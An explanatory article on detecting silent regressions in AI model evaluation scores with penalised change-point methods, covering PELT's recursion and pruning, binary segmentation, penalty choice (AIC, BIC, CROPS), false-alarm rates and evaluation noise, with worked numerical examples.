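# Using known release dates in penalised change-point detection to find silent regressions in AI model evaluation scores

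## Score series, releases and silent regressions

Change-point detection is a branch of statistics for finding the points where a sequence of measurements starts to behave differently. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (Truong, Oudre and Vayatis, 2018) traces it to industrial quality control in the 1950s, where the task was to locate a shift in the average of noisy readings. The same methods can be applied to AI models. A model already in use can get worse without anyone announcing it, and one way to notice is to give it the same kind of test every day, record the scores, and search for a day after which they were lower.

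A score series is the results of one evaluation, repeated on one deployed model or service, in time order. Most published scores don't form a series, because a developer usually evaluates a new model once, at launch, and publishes the results in a document called a model card. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) aims to fill this gap with about 100 pass/fail tests, ranging from naming a bird in a photograph to decoding a cipher. It runs them on 16 models from seven companies, daily for most models and less often for the expensive ones. A full run costs under $50. In the second half of August 2026, every model's score moved a little from day to day, enough to reorder the leaders, but no model showed a steady trend. An uneventful score series looks roughly like this, and the difficulty is telling a real drop from ordinary variation.

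Frequent testing can become expensive even when each test is cheap. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) mention an earlier project, DailyBench, which scored five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Several groups still have reason to pay for testing. A provider can check whether a change that passed its tests before launch holds up in service. Chauvin and colleagues point out that software developers want to avoid sudden failures in their products, researchers want to reproduce their experiments, and regulators who assessed a model once assume that the provider still serves the same one. Customers also have a reason not to rely on the provider's own testing. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that such testing cannot anticipate what each application needs. A program that expects replies in a fixed format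 may break after an update that looks like an improvement on every general benchmark.

### What can change behind an unchanged name

The name by which users reach a model covers much more than its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, sort possible changes into layers. At the model layer, the provider may train the weights further or store them at lower precision to save computing costs (quantization). The system layer contains the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text), safety filters, search tools, the rules that route a request to one model or another, and the amount of computation allowed per answer. The surface layer is the product through which people reach the model, so a chatbot and a programming interface (API) can behave differently under the same name.

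Serving software and hardware can also shift a model's output. Chauvin and colleagues list the version of the graphics-chip software and the particular set of chips among the possible causes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) covers a case in which infrastructure faults visibly worsened Claude's performance. Changing a default setting can also affect the results users get. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced some complaints about its coding product to a lower default level of reasoning effort, which did not affect the API.

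Some model names are aliases, which the provider can point at a new model at any time. According to Abraham and Bucknall, the Chinese company DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases over nineteen months. Other names are fixed. Anthropic states in its documentation that, starting with its 4.6 generation, each model name refers to a single snapshot whose weights and configuration it does not update. A fixed name removes one large source of change, but the software on the servers that run the snapshot may still change. Outsiders must also take the promise on trust. Abraham and Bucknall looked at nine providers and found none that lets an external party confirm that the model answering a request is the one described in the published evaluations.

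A silent update has been defined as a change that materially affects what users see and that the provider does not disclose. A silent regression is a worsening of behaviour that nobody announced or noticed when it began. An undisclosed update may be harmless or even welcome, and an announced release can contain a silent regression, because people may know that the model changed without knowing that it became worse at arithmetic. This last case makes release dates attractive as evidence. A release date is a known time at which the provider changed the model or the software around it, so a regression on that day would be unsurprising.

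The number of known release dates depends on who is analysing the scores. The provider's engineers can use a deployment log that includes every edit to a system prompt, while outsiders have the public changelog. Eight of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample keep a changelog, but the entries cover launches and prices much more reliably than changes in the behaviour of existing models, which fewer than half document by version. An outsider's list of dates is therefore short and weighted towards big events. An insider's list can be too long to be useful, because if a company changes something every day, every day is a release date and the list doesn't distinguish any day from the others.

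### Change points and the ways to get them wrong

A change point is the last observation before the distribution of the scores changes, and a segment is the stretch between two neighbouring change points, with the start and end of the record as the outer limits. If a model's true pass rate falls between day 45 and day 46, then day 45 is the change point and day 46 starts a new segment. Scores vary from day to day even when their distribution stays the same, just as two runs of 500 tosses of the same coin rarely give the same number of heads, so a difference between two days' scores does not by itself imply a change point.

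A detector makes a false alarm when it reports a change point where the underlying distribution did not change. It misses a change when the distribution did change and it reports nothing nearby. Noise makes it hard to date a change to the exact day, so "nearby" has to be defined numerically. Truong and colleagues count a true change as found if a reported change point lies within a chosen margin of it. With a margin of five days, a report at day 47 would count as finding the change at day 45, but a report at day 52 would not. Precision is the share of reported change points that match real ones, and recall is the share of real ones that the detector found. A detector that reported a change every day would have perfect recall but very low precision, so neither measure is very informative on its own.

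Offline methods search a finished record, while online methods take in scores as they arrive and try to raise an alarm soon after a regression begins. The natural measure for the online task is detection delay, the time from the start of a regression to the alarm. Detection delay is easily confused with error in dating the change. An analyst who first searches a 120-day record on its final day may correctly date a change to day 45, but will have learned of it 75 days late. That result is useful for reconstructing the model's history, but close to useless for a customer whose product was failing all that time.

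### Whether the scores changed, whether they got worse, and why

A change-point search addresses only whether a series changed, not whether the model got worse or what caused the change. Chauvin and colleagues, for example, sent a model the single letter "x" once an hour and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the first token of its reply. They then compared each day's readings with the next day's. Over more than four months, they flagged 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints (addresses at which providers serve a model). The letter "x" has no right answer, so a flag does not show whether the model got better or worse. It does not identify a cause either. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. Without a confirmed list of real changes, nobody can work out how many of the 37 were false alarms.

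A change point can mark an improvement, so the monitor has to compare the score levels on either side before raising an alarm. If a release lifts the pass rate from 70% to 74%, the detector should report a change point, but nobody should treat it as a regression. A lower score does not always mean a worse model, either. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues fail a correct answer if the model adds unrequested explanation, so a model that became more verbose would lose points even if its knowledge of birds had not changed. Whether that counts as a regression depends on what the user does with the answer, and it probably does if a program reads the reply automatically.

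A release can also raise the average score while one behaviour deteriorates. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three successive generations of four openly downloadable model families on five benchmarks of truthfulness, fairness and safety. Scores moved by an average of 8.0 percentage points between neighbouring generations, compared with 2.2 in a simulation of sampling noise alone, and 19 of the 40 movements were drops. Between the first and third generations of Google's Gemma family, the plain average of the five scores rose from 51.8 to 59.8 while the truthfulness score fell from 44.8 to 29.7, a drop that a monitor tracking only the average would have missed. These were small models with different names and, in Gemma's case, different sizes, so we can't use the figures to estimate how often regressions occur behind an unchanged name. They do show that an average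 can rise while one behaviour gets worse, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a release to ChatGPT users that looked good in most tests but was too eager to please.

An average score can stay the same while behaviour changes a lot. *RADE* (2026), a framework for managing systems built on language models, includes a drift statistic that measures such changes as the probability that two consecutive versions produce different outcomes on the same request. Suppose that after an update, 6% of all items go from pass to fail and another 6% go from fail to pass. The pass rate is unchanged, but the drift statistic, applied to passes and failures, is 12%. *RADE* stresses that a value above zero is not in itself a failure, since the new outcomes may be better. Someone should inspect the requests whose outcomes changed. However, an evaluator can compute the statistic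 only by running the same requests on both versions, so a series of daily averages on changing questions is not enough.

The cause of a change point is even harder to establish. The release is the obvious explanation for a change point that falls on a release date, but a serving fault may have begun the same day, or the evaluators may have changed their grading script. A detector that accepts weaker evidence on release dates will also tend to report more change points on those dates, even when nothing changed. Because the detector partly creates this clustering, the clustering is not proof that releases cause regressions.

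### A worked example: 120 days, four releases

Imagine a team that tests one model every day for 120 days. Each day it draws 500 fresh pass/fail items from a large, stable pool, and the model's true pass rate on that pool is 70%. Because the items are fresh, each daily score is an independent sample, and the textbook formula gives its variance:

0.7 × 0.3 / 500 = 0.00042

In percentage points, this is a variance of 4.2, or a standard deviation of about 2.05. If nothing is wrong, the score will fall between 66% and 74% on about 95% of days. Real series can be noisier. The provider releases new versions after days 20, 45, 70 and 90, so their first scores arrive on days 21, 46, 71 and 91.

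Suppose the release after day 45 lowers the true pass rate by three points, to 67%. No single day's score can reveal the drop, because an unchanged model scores 67% or less on about one day in thirteen, or around nine days in the whole record. Averaging over many days makes the drop much easier to detect. The average of the 25 scores before the release and the average of the 25 after it each have a standard deviation of about 0.41 points. The difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of about 0.58 points, and the three-point drop is about five times as large.

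That comparison assumed that the team knew where to split the series. Usually it does not, and a 120-day record has 119 possible splits. If the team tries them all, the largest difference will look impressive even when it is due to chance. Penalised methods therefore accept a change point only if splitting the series there improves the fit by more than a set amount, the penalty. Truong and colleagues observe that a search with a small penalty reports many change points that are only noise, while one with a large penalty reports only the most pronounced changes or none.

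The provider is known to have changed something at four of the 119 places. A date-informed penalty is lower at or near those four and higher elsewhere. The central question is whether this would help the team catch more real regressions, or catch them sooner, for the same number of false alarms. It looks likely to help with the three-point drop after day 45. But if the drop instead began after day 57, when there was no release, the higher penalty would make it harder to find than if the team had ignored the release dates. The drop might also start at the release but develop gradually over three weeks, leaving no abrupt change to detect. Or the release might damage some behaviour that none of the 500 daily items tests, in which case the scores would stay at 70% and no choice of penalty would help.

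## How PELT finds the best segmentation

If the team in the worked example knew that the model had changed at most once, it could try each of the 119 possible places for a change point and keep the best. But a model can change several times in four months, so the team has to consider combinations. Each place either has a change point or doesn't, so there are 2¹¹⁹ possible segmentations, or about 7 × 10³⁵. That is too many to list, as Truong and colleagues point out.

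PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time) finds the best segmentation without listing every possible one. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2012), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, built it by adding a pruning step to an older algorithm called optimal partitioning. Optimal partitioning already finds the best segmentation, and pruning reduces the computation by discarding candidate change points that cannot be part of it.

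### What PELT minimises

Write y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the scores in time order. The segment cost C(a..b) measures how badly one constant level fits the scores from day a to day b:

C(a..b) = ((y_a − m)² + … + (y_b − m)²) / σ²

Here m is the mean of those scores and σ² is the noise variance, the variance of daily scores when nothing is changing. A segment of identical scores has zero cost. A segment that contains a real drop has a high cost, because its mean lies between the levels before and after the drop and fits neither.

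Minimising the segment costs alone would be useless, since anyone can bring their sum to zero by making every day its own segment. PELT therefore adds a penalty β for each change point and minimises

(sum of segment costs) + β × (number of change points)

An extra change point lowers this total only if its gain, the fall in segment cost, is larger than β. When a change point splits a segment into parts with n₁ and n₂ scores, the gain is

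gain = (n₁ × n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)) × (difference between the two means)² / σ²

Take the three-point drop from the worked example, with 25 days on either side and a noise variance of 4.2. The gain is 12.5 × 9 / 4.2, or about 26.8. This is the square of the "five times as large" found earlier, so the gain is a familiar comparison of two averages in another form. A common default penalty is 2 ln n, which is about 9.6 for 120 scores, and the drop clears it easily. (How to choose β is a matter for the next section.)

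With a constant penalty, the value of σ² can change the optimal segmentation, because it determines how much misfit a change point must remove to outweigh its penalty. Maidstone, Hocking and colleagues (2014), in *On Optimal Multiple Changepoint Algorithms for Large Data*, remark that this kind of cost gives the same optimal segmentation for any σ, but that holds when the number of change points is fixed in advance. Their cost is also half the one used here, so a β of 10 here corresponds to a β of 5 there. Anyone copying a penalty from a paper or a software manual should check which cost goes with it.

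This cost is sensitive only to changes in the average score. If a model's scores became more erratic around the same average, splitting the series would reduce the cost very little. In their own tests, Killick and colleagues mostly used a cost designed for changes in variance, but the search works the same way with either.

### Building the answer one day at a time

Let F(s) be the lowest total that any segmentation of the first s scores can achieve. Suppose the best segmentation of those s scores has its last change point at t. Its final segment then runs from day t + 1 to day s, and contributes C(t+1..s) plus β for the change point. Everything up to day t must itself be the best segmentation of the first t scores. If a cheaper one existed, we could swap it in without touching the final segment, and the total would fall. The total is therefore F(t) + C(t+1..s) + β, and the only unknown is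 t. Optimal partitioning tries every possible t:

F(s) = minimum over t = 0, 1, …, s − 1 of ( F(t) + C(t+1..s) + β )

If t = 0, there is no change point, just one segment starting on day 1. The formula would still add β, so the algorithm starts with F(0) = −β to cancel it.

The algorithm computes F(1), then F(2), and so on up to F(n), each from the values before it. For each s it also stores the t that gave the minimum. It then reads off the change points backwards. The stored t for day n is the last change point, the stored t for the day of that change point is the one before it, and so on until it reaches 0.

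If the program keeps running totals of the scores and of their squares, it can compute the cost of any segment in a few operations, however long the segment is. Day s has s candidates, so a record of n scores needs n(n + 1)/2 evaluations. For 120 days that is 7,260 evaluations, compared with 7 × 10³⁵ possible segmentations. The work grows with the square of the record's length, so a record twice as long takes about four times the work.

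*Changepoint Detection as Model Selection* (Grantham, Clarke and Shi, 2026) labels a change by the first day of the new segment, so every index in its version of the recursion is shifted by one. Confusing the two numberings would cause a one-day error, which could matter when matching change points to release dates.

### Discarding candidates for good

PELT runs the same recursion but shortens the list of candidates as it goes. After computing F(s), it checks every earlier candidate t and drops it from all later steps if

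F(t) + C(t+1..s) + K ≥ F(s)

The constant K depends on the type of cost and is zero for squared deviations. With K at zero, adding β to both sides of the rule makes the left-hand side candidate t's total for day s. PELT drops a candidate once its total is at least β above the best total for that day. It keeps any candidate with a smaller gap, because later scores might make that candidate the best choice.

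Why can a dropped candidate never come back? Killick and colleagues put the proof in a supplement, and Grantham and colleagues write it out in full. It takes only a few lines. Consider any later day T. With t as the last change point, the final segment runs from t + 1 to T and contains day s. Splitting that segment at s lowers its cost by at least K:

C(t+1..T) ≥ C(t+1..s) + C(s+1..T) + K

Now add F(t) + β to both sides, and then use the condition under which PELT dropped t:

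F(t) + C(t+1..T) + β

≥ ( F(t) + C(t+1..s) + K ) + C(s+1..T) + β

≥ F(s) + C(s+1..T) + β

The first line is the total with t as the last change point, and the last line is the total with s instead. So s is at least as good as t on every later day, whatever the scores after day s turn out to be, and PELT can drop t permanently. It may later drop s as well, but only when some other candidate is at least as good as s.

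K is the reduction in cost that a split is guaranteed to bring, before any penalty. Here K is zero, because the gain formula never gives a negative value and gives exactly zero when the two parts have the same mean. For other costs K can be negative. Killick and colleagues also tried a cost that includes the information needed to describe each segment, and a split can increase that cost. Their formula gives a K of about −28 for a series of 1,000 observations, so a candidate had to fall β + 28 behind before they could safely drop it. Setting K too high would make the program faster, but it might discard the right answer.

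### Eight scores worked through

This example uses eight daily scores: 70, 71, 69, 70, 66, 65, 67, 66. The noise variance is 1 and β is 2 ln 8, about 4.16. Each row of the table shows the candidates t still on the list for day s, with the total F(t) + C(t+1..s) + β for each. F(s) is the smallest total in the row.

| Day s | Score | Totals for the remaining candidates | F(s) | Best t | Dropped afterwards |
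|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | t=0: 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 | none |
| 2 | 71 | t=0: 0.50; t=1: 4.16 | 0.50 | 0 | none |
| 3 | 69 | t=0: 2.00; t=1: 6.16; t=2: 4.66 | 2.00 | 0 | t=1 |
| 4 | 70 | t=0: 2.00; t=2: 5.16; t=3: 6.16 | 2.00 | 0 | t=3 |
| 5 | 66 | t=0: 14.80; t=2: 13.33; t=4: 6.16 | 6.16 | 4 | t=0, t=2 |
| 6 | 65 | t=4: 6.66; t=5: 10.32 | 6.66 | 4 | none |
| 7 | 67 | t=4: 8.16; t=5: 12.32; t=6: 10.82 | 8.16 | 4 | t=5 |
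| 8 | 66 | t=4: 8.16; t=6: 11.32; t=7: 12.32 | 8.16 | 4 | (end of series) |

For the first four days the best choice is t = 0, meaning no change. The fifth score, 66, makes t = 4 the best choice. One segment covering all five days would have a mean of 69.2 and a cost of 14.80. A change point at day 4 gives a total of 6.16, which is the sum of F(4) = 2 for the first four scores, 0 for the segment containing only the fifth score, and the penalty of 4.16. PELT then drops every candidate whose total is at least 6.16 + 4.16 = 10.32, which removes t = 0 and t = 2. It had already dropped t = 1 and t = 3, so t = 4 is the only candidate left from before day 5.

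Once PELT drops t = 0, it never again tests the possibility that the model hasn't changed since day 1. This is safe even after a single low score, because the proof guarantees that some segmentation with a change point will always be at least as good as one unbroken segment. For example, if the scores had returned to 70 on day 6 and stayed there, PELT could still have treated day 5 as a brief dip with a change point on either side.

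After day 8, the stored choices lead back from day 8 to day 4 and then to 0, so the best segmentation has a single change point at day 4. Its total cost is 8.16, made up of 2 for the first four scores, 2 for the last four and 4.16 for the penalty β. With no change point, the total is 36. Before the penalty, the change point therefore lowers the cost from 36 to 4, and this gain of 32 matches the formula's (4 × 4 / 8) × 4². If the scores had the noise variance of the 500-item test, 4.2, the gain would be 32 / 4.2 ≈ 7.6 and PELT would still detect the change. With a variance of 10, the gain would be 3.2, which is less than β, and PELT would detect no change.

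PELT computed 20 candidate totals here, and optimal partitioning would have computed 36. PELT dropped three candidates (t = 1, 3 and 5) because of exact ties, which are common in made-up round numbers but rare in real scores. The pseudocode of Killick and colleagues keeps tied candidates, which would raise the number of totals to 24 but produce the same segmentation.

### Binary segmentation and segment neighbourhood search

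Killick and colleagues considered binary segmentation the most widely used search method at the time of their paper. Binary segmentation first finds the single best change point in the whole series. If the gain exceeds the penalty, it splits the series there and repeats the procedure on each part until no worthwhile split remains. The method is very fast because its work is roughly proportional to n log n. It gives the right answer straight away on the eight scores above.

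Binary segmentation doesn't always find the best segmentation, because it tests for one change in stretches that may contain several. For example, if a fault lasts two days before the provider fixes it, the scores might be 70, 70, 70, 70, 67, 67, 70, 70, 70, 70. With a noise variance of 1, the penalty for each change point is 2 ln 10, or about 4.61. Treating the whole series as one segment gives a cost of 14.4. The best single split reduces this by only 2.4, less than the penalty, because one side still mixes good days with bad ones. Binary segmentation therefore reports no change. Two change points, after days 4 and 6, would reduce the segment costs to zero and add a total penalty of 9.21, which is below 14.4. PELT finds them because it doesn't require the first change point to be worthwhile without the second.

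Binary segmentation can also misplace a change point, and Grantham and colleagues note that it cannot correct an early error later. Truong and colleagues add that it is especially imprecise when changes are close together. This is a problem for a monitor because a regression followed by a quick fix produces two changes close together.

Like PELT, segment neighbourhood search is exact, but it finds the best segmentation for each number of change points in turn, from zero up to a maximum that the user sets. Each round uses a recursion like the one above, without the penalty. For the eight scores, the lowest segment costs with zero, one, two and three change points are 36, 4, 3 and 2. Adding β for each change point gives totals of 36, 8.16, 11.32 and 14.48, so one change point is again best.

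This search takes longer because its computation is proportional to n² times the maximum number of changes. If that maximum grows in proportion to the length of the series, the computation grows with n³. However, the user can apply any penalty that depends on the number of changes, and can see how the best segmentation varies with that number. Maidstone and colleagues prefer this search for exploring data interactively, and the penalised search when the penalty is known in advance.

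### What the original simulations found

Killick and colleagues compared PELT with the alternatives on simulated series of 100 to 50,000 observations. In the main set, which had 1,000 repetitions at each length, the variance changed about once every 100 observations. PELT's running time grew in proportion to the length of the series, while that of optimal partitioning grew with the square of the length. Binary segmentation took about as long as PELT in this setting, but could be orders of magnitude faster than PELT when the number of changes grew more slowly than the series or stayed at two.

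A detected change counted as correct if it fell within ten observations of a true one. PELT found more of the true changes than binary segmentation for the same share of false ones, and the difference grew as the series got longer. But when each series had just two changes, the two methods estimated the underlying variance almost equally well. A few months of daily scores, with perhaps a handful of changes, are closer to this second case. PELT's large advantage on long series with hundreds of changes is therefore weak evidence of how much it would improve on binary segmentation in AI monitoring.

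They also applied both methods to hourly wave heights in the North Atlantic from 2005 to 2012, looking for switches between stormy and calm periods. PELT found 17 change points, while binary segmentation found 6, none of them between 2008 and 2012. Forcing binary segmentation to return 17 did not help much, because the extra change points still missed the seasonal pattern. The true change points are unknown, so the authors judged the results by eye. Even so, the segmentation with the four-year gap is hard to defend, because the seasons kept alternating during those years.

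### When the running time is linear

The "linear time" in PELT's name holds only under certain conditions. Killick and colleagues prove that the expected running time is at most proportional to n for a likelihood-based cost, if segment lengths and levels are random and independent of each other. They also assume four further conditions, of which two are technical and usually hold, and two have more practical meaning.

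One condition is that very long segments must be rare enough (formally, the fourth power of the segment length must have a finite average), so the expected number of changes grows in proportion to the length of the series. This condition matters most. It is more natural when reading further along a genome, where more data brings more changes, than when measuring the same four months more often.

The other is that the changes must be large enough to pay for their penalties. For the squared-deviation cost, if the levels of different segments vary around their overall mean with variance v, the condition becomes

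v / σ² > β / (average segment length)

Suppose a model changes about once a month and its levels have a standard deviation of two points. With a noise variance of 4.2, the left side is 4 / 4.2, or about 0.95. With β = 9.6, the right side is 9.6 / 30, or 0.32, so the condition holds. Strictly, the theorem also applies only if β stays fixed as the series grows, and the default of 2 ln n increases with n. Killick and colleagues used a penalty that also grows with n in their simulations, and the running time was still linear.

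The pruning rule itself shows why changes are so important. Suppose that PELT has found no change so far. Then F(t) is just C(1..t) and F(s) is just C(1..s), and PELT can drop t only if

C(1..t) + C(t+1..s) ≥ C(1..s)

Until PELT finds a change, it can drop a candidate only in an exact tie, because splitting a segment never increases its cost. It therefore drops almost nothing and is as slow as optimal partitioning. Once it finds a change, it can drop many earlier candidates at once, as it did after the fifth score.

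Experiments support this. In *DUST*, Runge, Truong and Querné (2025) ran PELT on a simulated series of 10,000 observations with no changes, and it dropped no candidates. Maidstone and colleagues simulated 1,000 series with four changes each and found that PELT pruned only when the evidence of a change was particularly strong. Newer exact methods prune more. Maidstone and colleagues' algorithm, FPOP, tracks which candidate would be best for each possible level of the current segment and discards those that are best for none. They prove that it discards everything PELT would discard, at the same step or earlier. However, Runge and colleagues construct a steadily rising series for which no rule could safely drop a single candidate.

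The owner of a score series hopes for months without a change, but PELT's pruning is useless on such stretches.

### Why exactness matters more than speed here

A search over a few hundred scores hardly needs pruning. Runge and colleagues measured how long a series each method could process in ten seconds on a laptop, using simulated data with ten equal segments. Binary segmentation processed about 75 million observations and FPOP about 30 million. Optimal partitioning, which does no pruning, processed about 120,000, equivalent to more than three centuries of daily scores.

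At the same rate, the 7,260 evaluations for a 120-day record would take about ten microseconds. A program in a slower language might take a hundred times as long, which is still only about a millisecond. A company with 1,000 score series of a year each could search all of them without pruning in about a tenth of a second. If the team in the worked example treated every pass or fail as an observation, it would have 60,000 after 120 days, and the unpruned search would take two or three seconds and cost far less than running the model evaluations.

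The reason to use PELT on such data is therefore that it is exact. Optimal partitioning and FPOP return the same segmentation, so they would do equally well. PELT's practical advantage is that it is easy to get, since Killick and colleagues provide it in the R package changepoint and Truong and colleagues provide it in the Python package ruptures.

Exactness is particularly useful for comparing penalties. Suppose a team searches the same record twice, first with a constant penalty and then with one that is lower on release dates, and gets different change points. If both searches are exact, the difference must come from the penalty. With binary segmentation the team couldn't be sure, because a slightly different first split can change all the later ones. Jacobs and Chen (2026) prove in *Pi-Change* that the recursion and a modified pruning rule remain valid when the penalty varies with time,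 which makes this comparison possible.

PELT is guaranteed to find the best segmentation when each change point adds its own separate amount to the penalty, but not when each further change point adds less than the last. For penalties of the second kind, Killick and colleagues run PELT repeatedly, adjusting β to the number of changes found in the previous run until that number stays the same. This procedure may miss the best segmentation. In their test with the information-based cost, it beat an existing genetic algorithm on 91% of the simulated series, and for series of 1,000 observations its total was on average about 1 above the true minimum.

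An exact search also can't make up for a bad penalty. If β were 0.9 instead of 4.16 in the eight-score series, the lowest possible total would be 4.7, with change points at days 2, 4 and 6. PELT would correctly return all three, although the first and last only separate scores that differ by about a point of noise.

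## How a constant penalty sets the false-alarm rate

PELT accepts a change point only if its gain exceeds the constant penalty β, so β sets how much evidence a change point needs. By the formula in the previous section, the gain from splitting n₁ days from n₂ days is n₁ × n₂ / (n₁ + n₂), times the squared difference between the two means, divided by the noise variance.

Suppose the model in the worked example doesn't change until the release after day 90, which lowers its true pass rate by two points. By day 120 there are 90 days before the drop and 30 after it, so the first factor is 90 × 30 / 120 = 22.5. With a noise variance of 4.2, the gain is 22.5 × 4 / 4.2, or about 21.4. A one-point drop on the same date would give a gain of 22.5 / 4.2, or about 5.4. The common default penalty of 2 ln 120 ≈ 9.6 lies between the two gains, so PELT would report the two-point drop but not the one-point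 drop.

Those gains assume that the averages land exactly on the true pass rates, and noise will move them up or down. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz (2022), in *Detecting A Single Change-point*, give the distribution. At a fixed split, the difference between the means, measured in standard deviations, is a normal variable centred on its noise-free value, and the gain is its square. For the two-point drop the centre is 4.6 and the threshold is √9.6 ≈ 3.1, so the gain passes about 94% of the time. For the one-point drop it passes about 22% of the time. A drop of 1.3 points has roughly an even chance. (The true chances are slightly higher, because the search can also pick a neighbouring day with a larger gain.)

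The gain grows with the square of the drop but only in proportion to the amount of data, so a drop half as large takes about four times as many days to detect. The first factor never exceeds the smaller of n₁ and n₂, so years of earlier scores can't make up for having only a few days of scores after the drop.

### False alarms under the usual penalties

When the model hasn't changed, the two averages still differ by chance. The gain at any one fixed place then follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom (the distribution of a squared standard normal variable), which exceeds 9.6 about 0.2% of the time. A 120-day record has 119 places, so the chance that the gain exceeds 9.6 at one or more of them is at most 119 times that, or a little under a quarter.

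This bound is loose because neighbouring splits compare almost the same sets of days, so their gains rise and fall together. In simulations by Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz, the threshold needed for a given false-alarm rate grew much more slowly than 2 ln n. For 120 independent scores, the chance that the best single split has a gain above 9.6 is about 5%, by a standard approximation.

The table gives the same calculation for four common penalties. The last column shows the size of drop after day 90 that has an even chance of passing by day 120.

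| Penalty | β for 120 scores | Chance of passing at one fixed place | Approximate chance that the best split passes | Drop with an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 4.0 | 4.6% | 50% | 0.9 points |
| Hannan–Quinn | 6.3 | 1.2% | 25% | 1.1 points |
| BIC | 9.6 | 0.2% | 5% | 1.3 points |
| Modified BIC | 12.7 (after day 90) | 0.04% | 2% | 1.5 points |

These rates all assume independent, normally distributed noise with a known, constant variance, a single search of the finished record, and at most one change point. PELT can add several change points, which raises its false-alarm rate, especially when the penalty is small. Isolating one odd day in the middle of the record takes a change point on either side of it, so with β = 4 the gain must be at least 8. In about four out of ten unchanged records, at least one day has a gain that large.

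The first three penalties add a fixed amount for each parameter that a change point adds to the model. Killick and colleagues give this amount as 2 under the Akaike information criterion (AIC), ln n under the Bayesian information criterion (BIC, also called SIC), and 2 ln ln n under the Hannan–Quinn criterion. A change point adds two parameters, the new mean and the date, but some analysts leave out the date, which halves the penalty. According to the manual of the R package changepoint, *Methods for Changepoint Detection* (Killick, 2024), the option "SIC" counts the date and "SIC0" does not. For 120 scores, "SIC0" would set β to 4.8 and raise false alarms in roughly half of all unchanged records.

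Mistakes with units can be worse. Some programs don't divide the squared deviations by σ², so the penalty must be multiplied by σ² instead, giving 9.6 × 4.2 ≈ 40. A team that forgot this and entered 9.6 would have an effective threshold of 2.3, well below AIC's. If the team had also stored its scores as fractions (0.70 instead of 70), the effective threshold would be about 23,000 and PELT would never report a change.

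BIC is the usual default because of a guarantee about long records. *The Multiple Change-in-Gaussian-Mean Problem* (Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz, 2024) explains a 1988 proof that the chance of finding the right number of changes approaches 100% as the record grows. The proof assumes independent normal noise, a fixed number of changes of fixed size, and segments that lengthen in proportion to the record. BIC's penalty is essentially the smallest for which the proof works, and AIC's is too small. The guarantee doesn't determine the false-alarm rate for a 120-day record, so BIC's rate is near 5% here only by a convenient coincidence.

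The modified BIC adds a penalty of 3 ln n for each change point, plus the logarithm of each segment's share of the record. These logarithms are negative, so they reduce the penalty, most of all when a segment is very short. In a 120-day record, the penalty for a single change point is about 13.0 in the middle, 12.7 after day 90 and 9.6 after day 1. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz find this counter-intuitive, since it penalises closely spaced change points less than evenly spaced ones. In their experience, the criterion performs less well when it also determines where the change points go. Its inventors used it only to choose among segmentations that another method had already found.

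### CROPS: every penalty in a range

No penalty formula suits every series. In *Efficient penalty search for multiple changepoint problems*, Haynes, Eckley and Fearnhead (2014) simulated series with changes in both mean and variance. BIC tended to find too many changes when every series had ten, regardless of length, but found too few when there was one change per 100 observations. When the mean also wandered slowly within each segment, the right penalty was far above those of AIC, Hannan–Quinn and BIC, and all three produced many false alarms.

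Their response was CROPS (Changepoints for a Range of PenaltieS), an algorithm that finds the best segmentation for every penalty between two limits. It relies on the fact that the best number of change points can only fall or stay the same as β rises. The eight scores from the previous section show how it works, with limits of 0.9 and 40:

1. PELT runs at both limits. It finds three change points at 0.9, with a segment cost of 2, and none at 40, with a cost of 36.
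2. The totals for these two answers, 2 + 3β and 36, are equal at β ≈ 11.3. PELT runs there and finds one change point, with a cost of 4.
3. Between 11.3 and 40 the answers differ by only one change point, so no other number can occur. The switch comes where 4 + β = 36, at β = 32.
4. Between 0.9 and 11.3, the totals 2 + 3β and 4 + β are equal at β = 1. PELT runs there and finds nothing better than the answers it already has, so the search is complete.

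Four runs are enough to cover the whole range of β. The best segmentation has three change points when β is below 1, one when β is from 1 up to 32, and none when β is 32 or more. The usual penalties for eight scores all fall in the middle range, so they all give the same segmentation.

CROPS leaves the choice of penalty to the user. Haynes and colleagues suggest plotting the segment cost against the number of change points and looking for an "elbow", after which extra change points bring little improvement. They tried this on measurements from a borehole, where BIC had split the rock into 218 segments. The elbow was at about a dozen, and they judged 12 the most sensible by eye. This method is reasonable for studying one record but risky for a monitor, because someone who picks the penalty after seeing the results no longer has a known false-alarm rate.

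A safer use of CROPS is to calibrate the penalty in advance. The team can simulate 1,000 records in which nothing changes, find the penalty at which the last change point disappears from each, and choose a β that exceeds 95% of those values. This gives PELT a 5% false-alarm rate without restricting it to one change point. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz recommend simulation for setting thresholds, and *Multiple change-point detection via bottom-up scanning* (2026) also calibrates its penalty constant empirically. The simulated noise has to resemble the noise in real evaluation scores, however, which can differ from textbook noise in several ways.

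### Noise from the questions and noise from the answers

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates data noise, which comes from which questions are drawn for the test, from prediction noise, which comes from the model answering the same question differently on different runs. The team in the worked example draws fresh items every day, so its variance of 4.2 includes both. If it reused the same 500 items, data noise would no longer move the score from day to day, but prediction noise would remain.

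Wang found that a simple theoretical curve described the questions well across many benchmarks. Under this curve, a model gets most questions either right nearly every time or wrong nearly every time, and exactly half of the total variance is prediction noise, which would remain if the items were reused. This suggests that reusing them would cut the variance from 4.2 to about 2.1. The one-point drop after day 90 would then gain 10.7 instead of 5.4, and its chance of passing the BIC threshold would rise from 22% to 57%. By the same calculation, a benchmark of 100 fixed tests, about the size of GardenBench, would have a standard deviation of about 3.2 points at a 70% pass rate, so it is not surprising that the leaders in GardenBench changed places from day to day.

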